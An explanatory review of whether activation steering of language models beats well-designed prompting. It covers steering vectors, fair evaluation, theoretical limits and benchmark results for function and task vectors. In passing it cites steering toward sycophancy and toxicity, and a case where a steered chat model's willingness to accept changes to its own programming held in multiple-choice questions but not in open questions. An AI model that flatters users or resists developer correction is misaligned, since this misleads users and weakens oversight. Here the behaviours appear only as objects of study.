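# Does activation steering improve language model output beyond well-designed prompting?

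## How steering and prompting work, and what a fair comparison needs

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations and leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. Prompting changes the input instead, by adding an instruction, some examples, or both. People use the two methods for many of the same jobs, such as making answers more formal, more cheerful or less toxic.

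Anyone who can type to a model can prompt it, but steering requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have. Steering therefore ought to offer something that a well-written prompt cannot. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) write in *Steer Like the LLM* that steering methods "still struggle to outperform prompting", but they also propose one that sometimes does.

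### The steering operation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's vector and those of earlier tokens to compute a correction, which it adds to the token's vector. This running vector is called the token's residual stream. The vectors that the model computes at each layer are called its activations. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in early steering work, each token's residual stream has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

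Since each layer works by adding to the residual stream, a researcher can add something too. The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

where h is a token's activation at some chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h′ is what the next layer receives. Heyman and Vandeputte list six published lines of work that all apply this rule when the model generates text. These differ mainly in where v comes from.

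The commonest recipe for v is the difference in means. The researcher collects some texts that show a behaviour and some that do not, runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

Rimsky, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, used pairs of texts that contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end. They measured the difference between the two activations at that letter and averaged it over dozens of pairs. This close pairing matters because subtraction removes only what the two groups of texts share. If cheerful texts also happen to be longer than the gloomy ones, the resulting "cheerfulness" vector will partly represent length.

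In a toy example, activations have three numbers. Two cheerful texts give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average (3, 1, 1). Two gloomy texts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which average (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the cheerful average minus the gloomy one, or (2, −1, 0). The model has to continue "It was", and the three numbers stand for the words "lovely", "dull" and "a", in that order. It always writes the word with the highest number. For simplicity, the activations before steering are the same in every row below.

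| Steering strength | First new word | Second new word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (1, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 0) | It was a dull |
| α = 1 | (3, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 0) | It was a lovely |
| α = 4 | (9, −2, 4) | (9, −2, 0) | It was lovely lovely |

At strength 1 the vector changes the choice between "lovely" and "dull" without affecting the grammar, but at strength 4 it outweighs the number that kept the sentence grammatical. Real models have many more dimensions, and more layers between the addition and the output, but they fail in much the same way. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, steered the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment. Nothing changed at strengths 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 the model repeated "bitter taste is bitter" in a loop, and at 2 it produced "the taste is unpleasant." They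 found that repetition was common at higher strengths, and their example shows that a small change in strength can determine whether a sentence is good or broken.

### Kinds of prompt

"Prompting" covers a range of inputs for a task such as summarising a newspaper article in one sentence, and the weakest are hardly attempts to control the output.

A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples. In a summarisation task, it might be the article alone, with the task left unstated, or the article with "Summarise this in one sentence" above it. Researchers use the same name for both, so readers can't tell which was used when a table of results lists only a "zero-shot baseline". A few-shot prompt contains worked examples, such as three articles with their summaries, and can also include an instruction. Examples often help. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a 2026 comparison of prompts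 and steering methods, found that few-shot prompts improved on prompting without examples.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that an application developer places before the whole conversation, and model developers train chat models to give it particular weight. Another language model can also write the prompt. A user can simply describe the desired behaviour to a capable model and ask it for an instruction, while more elaborate programs search for a better prompt. GEPA, the prompt optimiser used as the baseline in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), tests a hand-written prompt, has a model analyse the cases that failed, and proposes a revision.

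All of these work by adding tokens that stay in the input. Every later token can draw on their activations through attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) contrasts this lasting presence with methods that must repeat their intervention at each step of generation.

### Where steering came from

Subramani and colleagues tested whether a vector could make an unmodified model output any chosen sentence. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train neural networks, until the smallest GPT-2 model gave that sentence a high probability. This worked almost perfectly. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive review sentences and, separately, for 100 negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages to flip the sentiment of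 new sentences.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector without the optimisation. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, multiplied the difference by a strength, and added the result to the model's activations during an ordinary run. With the vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Making a vector took only one pair of words, so an idea could be tested in minutes.

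Turner and colleagues also wrote that prompting has limited reliability and that they wanted to steer models "more reliably and effectively" than prompt engineering does. They suspected that steering could bring out abilities that prompts might not. For example, a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, yet it will assign a low probability to eloquent mathematical prose because its training data had none. Perhaps no prompt would bring out such prose, but a vector might, by activating both kinds of machinery at once. This is a reason to look for cases where steering works better than prompting, but it depends on there being no prompt that works, which is hard to establish. In this example it is also hard to believe that no prompt would work, because a current model follows the instruction "write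 this proof eloquently".

Steering has been less reliable than hoped. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and often went the opposite way.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treat steering as part of a broader approach that combines reading and control. Reading means finding a direction in the activations that tracks a concept such as honesty. Control, which includes steering, means changing the activations along that direction. Besides adding or subtracting a vector, they considered amplifying whatever the activation already had along the direction, or removing that component. They also tried computing a new vector for each input by running the input under two opposed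 prompts and taking the difference in activations. This was considerably stronger than using a fixed vector, but it required extra computation on every run. Much steering starts from prompts in this way, which makes it harder to say what a comparison between steering and prompting is testing.

### What to hold equal

A fair comparison first requires giving both methods the same information. If a researcher builds a vector from 100 labelled examples, the prompt's author should see those examples too and be able to include as many as help. Likewise, a prompt that defines the behaviour in detail contains information missing from a vector made from two bare words. Exact equality may be impossible, since there is no obvious way to build a written definition into a vector, but a study can at least report what information each method used. *Who's Keeping Score?* is a good example, although its "steering"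 means users correcting an automatic scoring tool, not changing activations. In its experiments, the tool and GEPA were given the same examples, rules and target distributions, and GEPA had a stated budget of trials.

Comparisons most easily go wrong in tuning. Steering has several settings: the layer, the strength, the token positions, and the text used to derive the vector. Turner and colleagues searched over both layer and strength. The source text gets less attention than it should. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) held the intervention fixed and changed only the source of the activations, and steering success changed substantially across three models and four families of task. If someone tries ten layers at four strengths and compares the best of those forty attempts with the first prompt that came to mind, some of the gap comes from the extra attempts. Prompts also improve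 with effort. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the experimenters revised their prompts over four to six rounds, reading sample outputs and adding definitions, format limits and other components. They warn that unoptimised prompts would probably have inflated steering's apparent margin. Researchers should tune both methods on data that the final test does not include, however many attempts each method gets.

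Both methods must also be tested on the same model, and preferably on several. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, where the original studies had used a handful, and found that results varied substantially. One of the methods was function vectors, which are activations taken from a prompt that specifies a task and inserted elsewhere to trigger it. Upgrading a model can also change which method does better. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Turner and Mark Kurzeja described vectors that raised the scores of two Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With the next version of those models, the prompting baselines became much stronger, the vectors no longer beat them, and the project ended.

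A fair comparison tests both methods on the same inputs, which should resemble the intended use. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction from its developers. They asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming that would make it speak more formally. Given two lettered options, the steered model chose to authorise the change. Asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. If the comparison had used only multiple-choice questions, the steering would have looked successful.

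A fair comparison must also measure both the intended effect and the damage to the text. To measure the effect, researchers may count the words an output shares with a human-written reference text, as ROUGE scores do, or have a second language model, called a model judge, grade the output. With either method, one output per input is weak evidence. When Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-sighted choices, it gave a short-sighted word and a far-sighted word the same probability, 0.39 each, so chance would decide which of the two appeared.

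Researchers should also test whether steering damages the text, because a large enough α can make a concept appear everywhere and ruin the sentence, as in the toy case. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scores steered text for fluency and relevance to the instruction as well as for the target concept, using 500 concepts with ten test cases each, and adds benchmarks of knowledge, social bias and mathematics. The losses can be modest. When Rimsky and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy vector from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability it gave to the correct answer on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from 63% to 58%. Adding the same vector raised it by a point. Researchers should run the same checks on the prompted model, since a prompt can also spoil the text. Because α is adjustable, the most informative comparison is how much of the intended effect each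 method produces at the same level of fluency.

### Three claims

"Steering works better" can mean that steering beats no prompt, an ordinary prompt, or the best prompt anyone can find. These claims need different evidence, and papers do not always make clear which one their experiment supports.

The toxicity experiment by Turner and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They had Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model continue a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. For comparison, they reused results from earlier work, including one for prompting.

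| OPT with | Toxicity (lower is better) | Disfluency (lower is better) | Relevance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| A prompt | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| A steering vector | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |

Compared with the unmodified model, the vector reduces toxicity by about 16%, with some loss of fluency and relevance. Compared with the prompted model, it reduces toxicity by 44% and does better on every measure. But the 44% reduction is less impressive than the 16% one, because the prompt made the model more toxic and far less fluent than it was with no prompt. The prompt may have had this effect partly because OPT was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. The experiment supports the claim that steering beats no prompt, but it provides almost no evidence about how steering compares with a competent prompt on a model that follows instructions.

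Showing that steering beats no prompt is still useful because it establishes that the vector has an effect, which may be the main thing a researcher studying the model's internals wants to know. The evaluation that Pres and colleagues propose is designed to test only this, so the baseline it requires is the same model without the intervention. Someone deciding how to build a product needs to know at least whether steering beats a sentence or two of instruction, since that is the realistic alternative.

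*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) separates the second claim from the third with unusual care. For each of 20 concepts, the experimenters wrote five prompts and built their vectors from those same prompts. They scored both methods on 100 held-out questions, using one judging procedure that covered both the concept and coherence. They report the five prompts' average score and the best prompt's score, with the average as the default baseline. The average is the fairer comparison because the vector was built from only those five prompts. The best score is optimistic because they used the test questions themselves to pick the best prompt. After an extended search over steering settings, steering matched or beat the average prompt score for some concepts but still fell well short for others.

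Nobody can test every prompt, and the best of five may be worse than one that wasn't tried. The third claim therefore always depends on which prompts were tried, and a study that makes it should report who or what wrote the prompts, how many were tried and how the best was chosen. The "well-designed" prompt in this report's title is a standard somewhere between those in the second and third claims. Such a prompt states the task, includes examples where they help, and has been revised a few times using data outside the test.

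## Whether an added vector can do what a prompt does

No experiment can try every prompt, but a mathematical argument can sometimes cover all of them. From such arguments, researchers have so far concluded, roughly, that an added vector can't exactly reproduce a prompt's effect but can put a model into a state that no prompt can. These results don't establish which method produces better text.

### A prompt as a vector for each token

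Since a prompt changes a model's activations, one can write its effect in the same form as steering. Heyman and Vandeputte have a model write a response under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and then run the model over that same response with the instruction removed. At any given layer, each token of the response now has two activations, and the difference between them is the prompt's effect on that token:

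hᵢ(with prompt) = hᵢ(without prompt) + Δᵢ

Here i is the token's position in the response, and Δᵢ is a vector that depends on the two versions of the prompt and on the response up to that token. The equation is exact, but only because Δᵢ is by definition the gap between the two activations. The interesting question is whether something simpler could replace Δᵢ. Ordinary steering adds the same vector, αv, at every token, and this would match the prompt under two assumptions:

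1. Every Δᵢ points in the same direction, so that Δᵢ = cᵢv for some number cᵢ.
2. Every Δᵢ has the same size, so that cᵢ is the same number, α, at every token.

Heyman and Vandeputte consider the first assumption plausible, because earlier work had found single directions that control a behaviour. Their measurements contradict the second. At layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed some tokens of the response strongly and others hardly at all. They saw the same unevenness with other behaviours and models. The strong effects tended to fall on punctuation between sentences and on places where the response could have become sycophantic or not. This pattern would be expected if a prompt matters most where the response could continue in different ways. For example, a reply that begins with "I" can go on to agree or disagree, but the first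 half of a long word leaves little choice about the second.

The first assumption also fails for some prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte trained interventions that used a single direction but varied its strength by token. For several formatting instructions, training barely improved the match with the prompted activations, which suggests that those prompts act along more than one direction.

If one vector has to stand in for many different effects, the obvious compromise is their average. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, show that this average has the smallest total squared error of any single vector. That gives some justification for the difference in means, which researchers had adopted largely because it worked. But the best single vector may still be a poor copy. Suppose that a prompt acts on three tokens along one direction, with strengths 7,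 1 and 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total squared error | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No steering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1 |
| Average vector | 3 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 1.5 |

The average vector supplies less than half of the prompt's effect where it was large, and three times as much where it was small.

The last column divides each token's error by the size of the prompt's effect on that token. Heyman and Vandeputte use a similar measure, on which an unsteered model scores 1. When they added a constant vector at one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the score at that layer rose above 1, meaning the activations were further from the prompted ones than without steering. The score fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects the mismatch. The measure itself may account for some of the high score, as it does in the toy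 case, where the average vector halves the squared error but still scores worse than no steering. Tokens that the prompt barely affected dominate a relative score, and they may or may not matter for the text.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the same effect in terms of the model's weights. In each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, a feed-forward network processes what attention has collected, starting by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be what attention passes on for some token without the prompt, and a + δ what it passes on with the prompt. The prompt then turns Wa into W(a + δ). One can get the same product without the prompt by replacing W with

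W + (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

When this matrix multiplies a, the term aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator, which leaves Wa + Wδ. The added matrix has rank one, so two vectors are enough to build it. Transformers also add a directly to the feed-forward network's output, so δ must be added there too. This second correction has the form of a steering vector. A prompt's effect on one token in one layer therefore equals a small change to the weights plus an added vector.

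Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended an early version of the result to all token positions, to layers after the first, and to blocks with layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models use.

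This result has limited use for steering. The exact correction depends on a and δ, which both differ from token to token, and Dherin and colleagues conclude that no single fixed update is likely to be exact. Finding the correction also requires running the model with the prompt. And because the identity is algebra that holds for any weights, even those of an untrained model, it can't explain why some prompts work well and others badly.

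A fixed approximation might still be good enough. Mazzawi and colleagues tested one on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, by removing the instruction from the input and giving every layer an averaged vector and a fitted matrix instead.

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with the fixed vector and matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
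| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The approximation matched the prompt on arithmetic and came close on translation, but fell far behind on capitals. It has more freedom than a steering vector because it changes weights as well as activations, but it still lost much of the benefit of a short instruction. With the invented pairs, accuracy also dropped sharply when the questions were laid out differently from those used for fitting.

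These approaches all try to correct the tokens that come after the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* instead considers changing a token already in the input so that it has the same effect as an extra one. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. In each head, an earlier token has a key, which helps determine how much attention it receives, and a value, which is what it contributes. A later token has a query, which the head compares with the keys. An added prompt token adds a key and a value. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that altering the last input token can give a head exactly the same output as adding a prompt token. The main condition is that some change to the token must affect how much attention it receives without affecting what it contributes.

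The alteration is built for one query, but it also works for some others. With one prompt token, a query can vary in all but one or two of its dimensions without affecting the match. Each further prompt token can constrain another dimension. A head's queries often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so a prompt of a few hundred tokens could rule out an exact match across different queries. In tests on a model's real attention computation, more prompt tokens generally made the match less accurate. The proof covers a single layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it doesn't show whether any set of vectors could reproduce a prompt's effect through a whole model.

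### Prompts and vectors as shifts in belief

A vector might fail to copy a prompt's activations and still have the same effect on what the model writes. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model the outputs directly. They treat a language model as if it held a belief about which concept, such as a persona, its answers should express. This belief is a probability, which they estimate from the answers. In their Bayesian account, steering changes the prior (the probability before any evidence), while worked examples in the prompt supply evidence that then shifts the probability.

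The two effects add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for the concept divided by the probability against it:

log-odds = am + b + γNᵏ

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, and a is the shift from each unit of steering. The constants γ and k describe how evidence from the examples accumulates, with k below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues fit the four constants to the model's behaviour.

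Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5. Without steering or examples, the log-odds are −4, a probability of about 2%. Without steering, the model needs 64 examples to reach even odds, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. It needs 36 at steering strength 1 and 16 at strength 2.

According to the formula, the probability should follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, and a similar curve as steering strength increases. Because the two effects add, the steering strength should also determine how many examples it takes to tip the model from one behaviour to the other.

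Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas, including a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers in character. They fitted the constants on some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and actual tipping points at 0.97. Results were similar on a different task, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for sentences.

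These are strong fits, but the held-out strengths came from the same tasks as the fitted ones, and the formula describes averages over many questions. The tests support the claim that the effects of examples and steering add up. They are weaker evidence that anything like Bayesian inference happens inside the model, since another mechanism could produce the same curves. The formula held only between strengths −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond some point, stronger steering no longer produced more of the behaviour. In one model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues tested only concepts with two sides and only one method of making the vector.

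Within that range, according to the account, steering can substitute for examples. In the toy case, a vector at strength 2 replaces 48 of them. A long enough prompt could still produce any behaviour the vector does, because the evidence term keeps growing with N. Steering could therefore help when examples are scarce or the context is short. But the experiments measured only the probability of a one-word answer, so they don't show whether a steered paragraph reads as well as a prompted one.

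### Internal states that no prompt produces

An early result appeared to show that hidden layers allow more control than the input does. Subramani and colleagues added their optimised vectors at different places in a 12-layer GPT-2 model and measured how well each recovered its target sentence. They used BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences and gives a perfect match 100. Vectors added to the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, scored 34. Those added in layers 6 and 7 scored 100, and still scored above 99 when added only at the first step of generation. Vectors added just before the model turned its activations into word probabilities scored 7.

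So the middle layers are a good place to steer, but the low score at the input is weak evidence about what prompts can do. A vector added to the embeddings shifts the existing tokens, whereas a prompt adds new ones. A prompt could include the target sentence and ask a model that follows instructions to copy it.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. A model has a limited vocabulary and a maximum input length, so there are finitely many prompts, and the activations they produce at a layer are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves an activation off one of these points, and it would land exactly on another only by an extraordinary coincidence.

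The proof covers random vectors first, then vectors made by difference in means. A vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token can do so, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

The proof assumes that the functions inside the network are smooth in a particular sense, as common choices such as GELU are, and that the weights start from random values and go through a finite number of training steps. For difference in means, it also assumes that the example texts vary in length and wording. These assumptions are realistic. A less realistic one is that activations are exact numbers, because computers round them. The theorem does not cover rounding, but Mishra and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiments on a version of Llama 3.2 1B with weights rounded to four bits.

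A larger limit is that the theorem concerns only exact matches. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than ten decimal places, yet some ten-place number is always extremely close to it. Similarly, a steering vector too small to change a single word would still take the model to a state that no prompt reaches exactly. The practical question is whether some prompt comes close enough to have the same effect, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

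Their experiments used a search method that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, one token at a time. On three small models, it recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt, which produced the ordinary, unsteered response. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original, so they also tried putting up to 64 worked examples before the question. As they added examples, Llama 3.2 1B behaved more like the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

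Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence against treating steering and examples as equivalent, which Bigelow and colleagues do. But the two results are compatible, because Bigelow and colleagues predict how likely an answer is, and quite different internal states can make the same answer equally likely.

### Different states and better text

Mishra and colleagues write that steered behaviour "is not exhibited by any real prompt", which goes further than their theorem. One of their own tests is a counterexample. They put a steered response into a prompt and told Llama 3.2 1B to copy it. The model did so word for word, though its activations still differed from those of the steered run. Copying is not a practical alternative to steering, since someone must already have the text, but it shows that a prompt can produce the same text as steering even when it cannot produce the same activations.

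An unusual state is not necessarily a useful one. A model's later layers learned to process activations that come from text, and a steered activation may be unlike any that occurred in training. One result is the repetitive sentences that appear at high steering strengths. Turner and colleagues used the example of eloquent mathematical prose to illustrate the idea that steering reaches states that prompts do not, and that some of those states yield better writing than any prompt. The theorem supports only the first part of this idea, and the second part needs evidence from the writing itself.

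An intervention can be useful even if it doesn't copy a prompt's effect on the model. For some instructions, Heyman and Vandeputte got better results by training an intervention to make the desired response likely than by training it to match the prompt's activations. Those activations may include a good deal that the task doesn't need.

Even if a suitable vector exists, a researcher may not find it. The proof about attention heads constructs its vector from full knowledge of the prompt token that the vector replaces. A difference in means comes from a sample of texts, and no theorem guarantees that it will be close to the best vector.

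Finally, the theory does little to predict which behaviours suit steering. The equations have the same form for a cheerful tone as for biographical facts, but the methods do not work equally well for both. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits, scoring 90.8 against 87.9 for a prompted Llama model. It did much worse when the model had to play a character that requires specific knowledge, such as Marie Curie.

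## Short answers and multiple choice: vectors against prompts

The easiest way to compare steering with prompting is to ask questions whose answer is a single word or letter, because nobody has to judge style or fluency. For example, a researcher gives the model "Egypt", checks whether it continues with "Cairo", and counts the correct answers over a few dozen countries. On such tests, a vector can raise a model's accuracy from almost nothing to well over half, but a prompt that states the task or shows a few examples usually does at least as well.

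### Turning a prompt into a vector

A language model can infer a task from examples. Given "Japan → Tokyo, Peru → Lima, Kenya → Nairobi, Egypt →", a capable model writes "Cairo", although the prompt never mentions capitals. The model's activations must therefore represent the task by the last arrow. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to find this representation and move it into another prompt.

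They first ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on many such prompts for one task and averaged its activations at the last token. Then they gave the model a new word with no examples and added the average to its activations. For antonyms, adding it at layer 12 made the model give the right word 24.3% of the time.

To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that matter most for the task. With countries and capitals, the procedure works like this:

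1. Run the model on prompts with several country–capital pairs and a new country. Keep the prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the capitals, so that the examples no longer follow any rule ("Japan → Lima, Peru → Nairobi"). The model now struggles with Egypt.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "Cairo" rises. Do this for every head, on many tasks.
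4. Take the heads with the largest average effect, and add together their average outputs for the country–capital task.

The result is the function vector. GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues used only ten of them. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. This is ordinary steering with a strength of 1. Given only "Egypt", the model then tends to answer "Cairo". Because the same vector works for other countries, it must represent the task rather than the answer. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the later layers look up the answer.

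Also in 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson proposed a simpler version, the task vector. As Da Silva and colleagues describe it, a task vector is the model's whole activation at one layer, at the last token of a prompt with examples. It replaces the activation in the new prompt instead of being added to it (h′ = v). This method needs no search for heads, and its only setting is the layer.

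### A baseline with no instruction

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on six main tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation from English to French. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Query alone | Query with function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The gains are large, and on 34 further tasks the vectors still reached 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. But the gains show only that steering beats using no prompt, because the input in the middle column is just a word in a question-and-answer layout, with no instruction or examples.

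The model can't do well on such inputs, however capable it is. The tasks include matching countries to capitals and countries to currencies, and for either one the model may be given only "Egypt". If it answers "Cairo", it is right on one task and wrong on the other. The correct answer to "hot" could be "cold", "Hot", "chaud" or "heiß", depending on the task. When k tasks share an input but have different answers, a model that always gives the same answer can average at most 1/k across them, which is 25% for four tasks.

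The scoring allows a better comparison, between the vector and a ten-example prompt. Todd and colleagues counted only the queries that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained ten examples, so that prompt scores 100% by construction. The vector scores about 16 points lower in Llama 2 70B and more than 42 points lower in GPT-J. They report similar results when they include the other queries.

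They also inserted the antonym vector into ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began as a request for a word's meaning, the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. When the request was for a synonym, the rate rose from 2.4% to 52.7%. So a function vector doesn't depend on the layout of the prompt it came from, and it can override the request in the text. But the low rates without the vector don't show that prompting works poorly, because neither sentence was a request for an antonym. A fair test would compare the vector with a prompt such as "The opposite of hot is".

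### One example, four examples and ten

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, provide a more useful comparison. They tested task vectors on 33 tasks in five categories and included ordinary prompts with up to four examples. These are their results for Pythia-12B, a model trained to continue text:

| Type of task | Query alone | Query with task vector | One example | Four examples |
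|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, such as capitals | 6.6% | 63.3% | 61.8% | 78.4% |
| Algorithmic, such as the next letter | 14.1% | 84.7% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| Translation | 8.6% | 62.1% | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Linguistic, such as plurals | 12.5% | 82.6% | 57.1% | 88.9% |
| Two-way, such as swapping upper and lower case | 10.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% | 57.9% |

On knowledge tasks, the vector raised accuracy by almost 57 points, and a single example in the prompt raised it by 55. The 1.5-point difference is within the variation between repeated trials. On the larger Llama-13B, the single example scored 69.5% and the vector 68.8%.

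On other types of task, the vector beat a prompt with one example, by 12 points on algorithmic tasks, 19 on translation and 25 on linguistic tasks. The pattern was the same on Llama-13B. But each vector came from a prompt with ten examples, so it drew on ten times as many examples as the prompt it beat. Dong and colleagues also report the vector's accuracy at its best-performing layer, whereas the prompt had no setting to tune. A prompt with four examples beat the vector in every category except algorithmic tasks, and in all five categories on Llama-13B. Averaged over all tasks on Llama-13B, the vector scored 72.3%, close to the 72.9% for a prompt with two examples.

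In a separate test on Llama-7B, both methods got ten examples. The test covered 16 tasks in eight pairs that reverse each other, such as English to French and French to English. The prompt did better on 14 tasks, the two methods tied on one, and the vector won English to French by one point. Many of the gaps were small. In turning present-tense verbs into "-ing" forms, the prompt scored 99% and the vector 95%. The largest gap was in turning past participles into the present tense, where the prompt scored 94% and the vector 65%.

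The vector did much worse when a task combined an operation with its reverse. When the model had to switch a letter from uppercase to lowercase or from lowercase to uppercase, it scored 100% with ten examples in the prompt and 55% with the vector. With the vector, it produced the right letter but often in the wrong case.

Dong and colleagues explain this by proposing that a task vector acts like one example, blended from the ten in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer, a single example with input x and output y teaches the model a matrix of the form

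W = yxᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. In a two-way task, W must turn x into y and y into x. Both results lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice must return x, so c² = 1. The matrix can therefore only copy its input (c = 1) or reverse its sign (c = −1).

The result in real models fits this account fairly well. The two exceptions, where vectors still worked, were copying a letter and giving antonyms, and one might think of giving an antonym as reversing a sign. Real transformers are more complicated than the one in the proof, so the match doesn't establish that they work this way. If a vector is like one example, it must often be better than a randomly picked one, given its 25-point lead on linguistic tasks. A blend of ten examples may identify the task more clearly than any one of them.

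### Vectors made from instructions

Most chat model users write an instruction without examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, therefore made function vectors from instructions.

The researchers gave a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, examples of about 50 tasks and had it write instructions for each, such as "Map country names to their capitals". For each task and smaller model, they kept the five instructions that worked best on training data. They then averaged the activations of the important attention heads over 100 prompts that the model had answered correctly, 20 per instruction. Adding the resulting vector raised accuracy on the bare query from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

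Their appendix gives the same models' accuracy with the instructions left in the prompt. "Chat" and "Instruct" mark versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Query alone | Ten examples | Instruction (average of best five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 74.0% | 58.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.9% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.7% | 84.6% | 85.1% |

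With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a one-sentence instruction raises accuracy from 7.7% to 85.1%, and the best instruction for each task gives 88.7%. A vector distilled from those instructions recovers only part of this gain. Davidson and colleagues added the vector at a fixed depth. Choosing the best layer for each model raised the scores but did not change the overall pattern.

The table also shows that the bare query is a misleading baseline. In all five model families tested, training a model to follow instructions made it better at the tasks when it was given an instruction and worse when it wasn't. The same vector would therefore seem more useful in the instruction-trained model if its effect were measured from the bare query.

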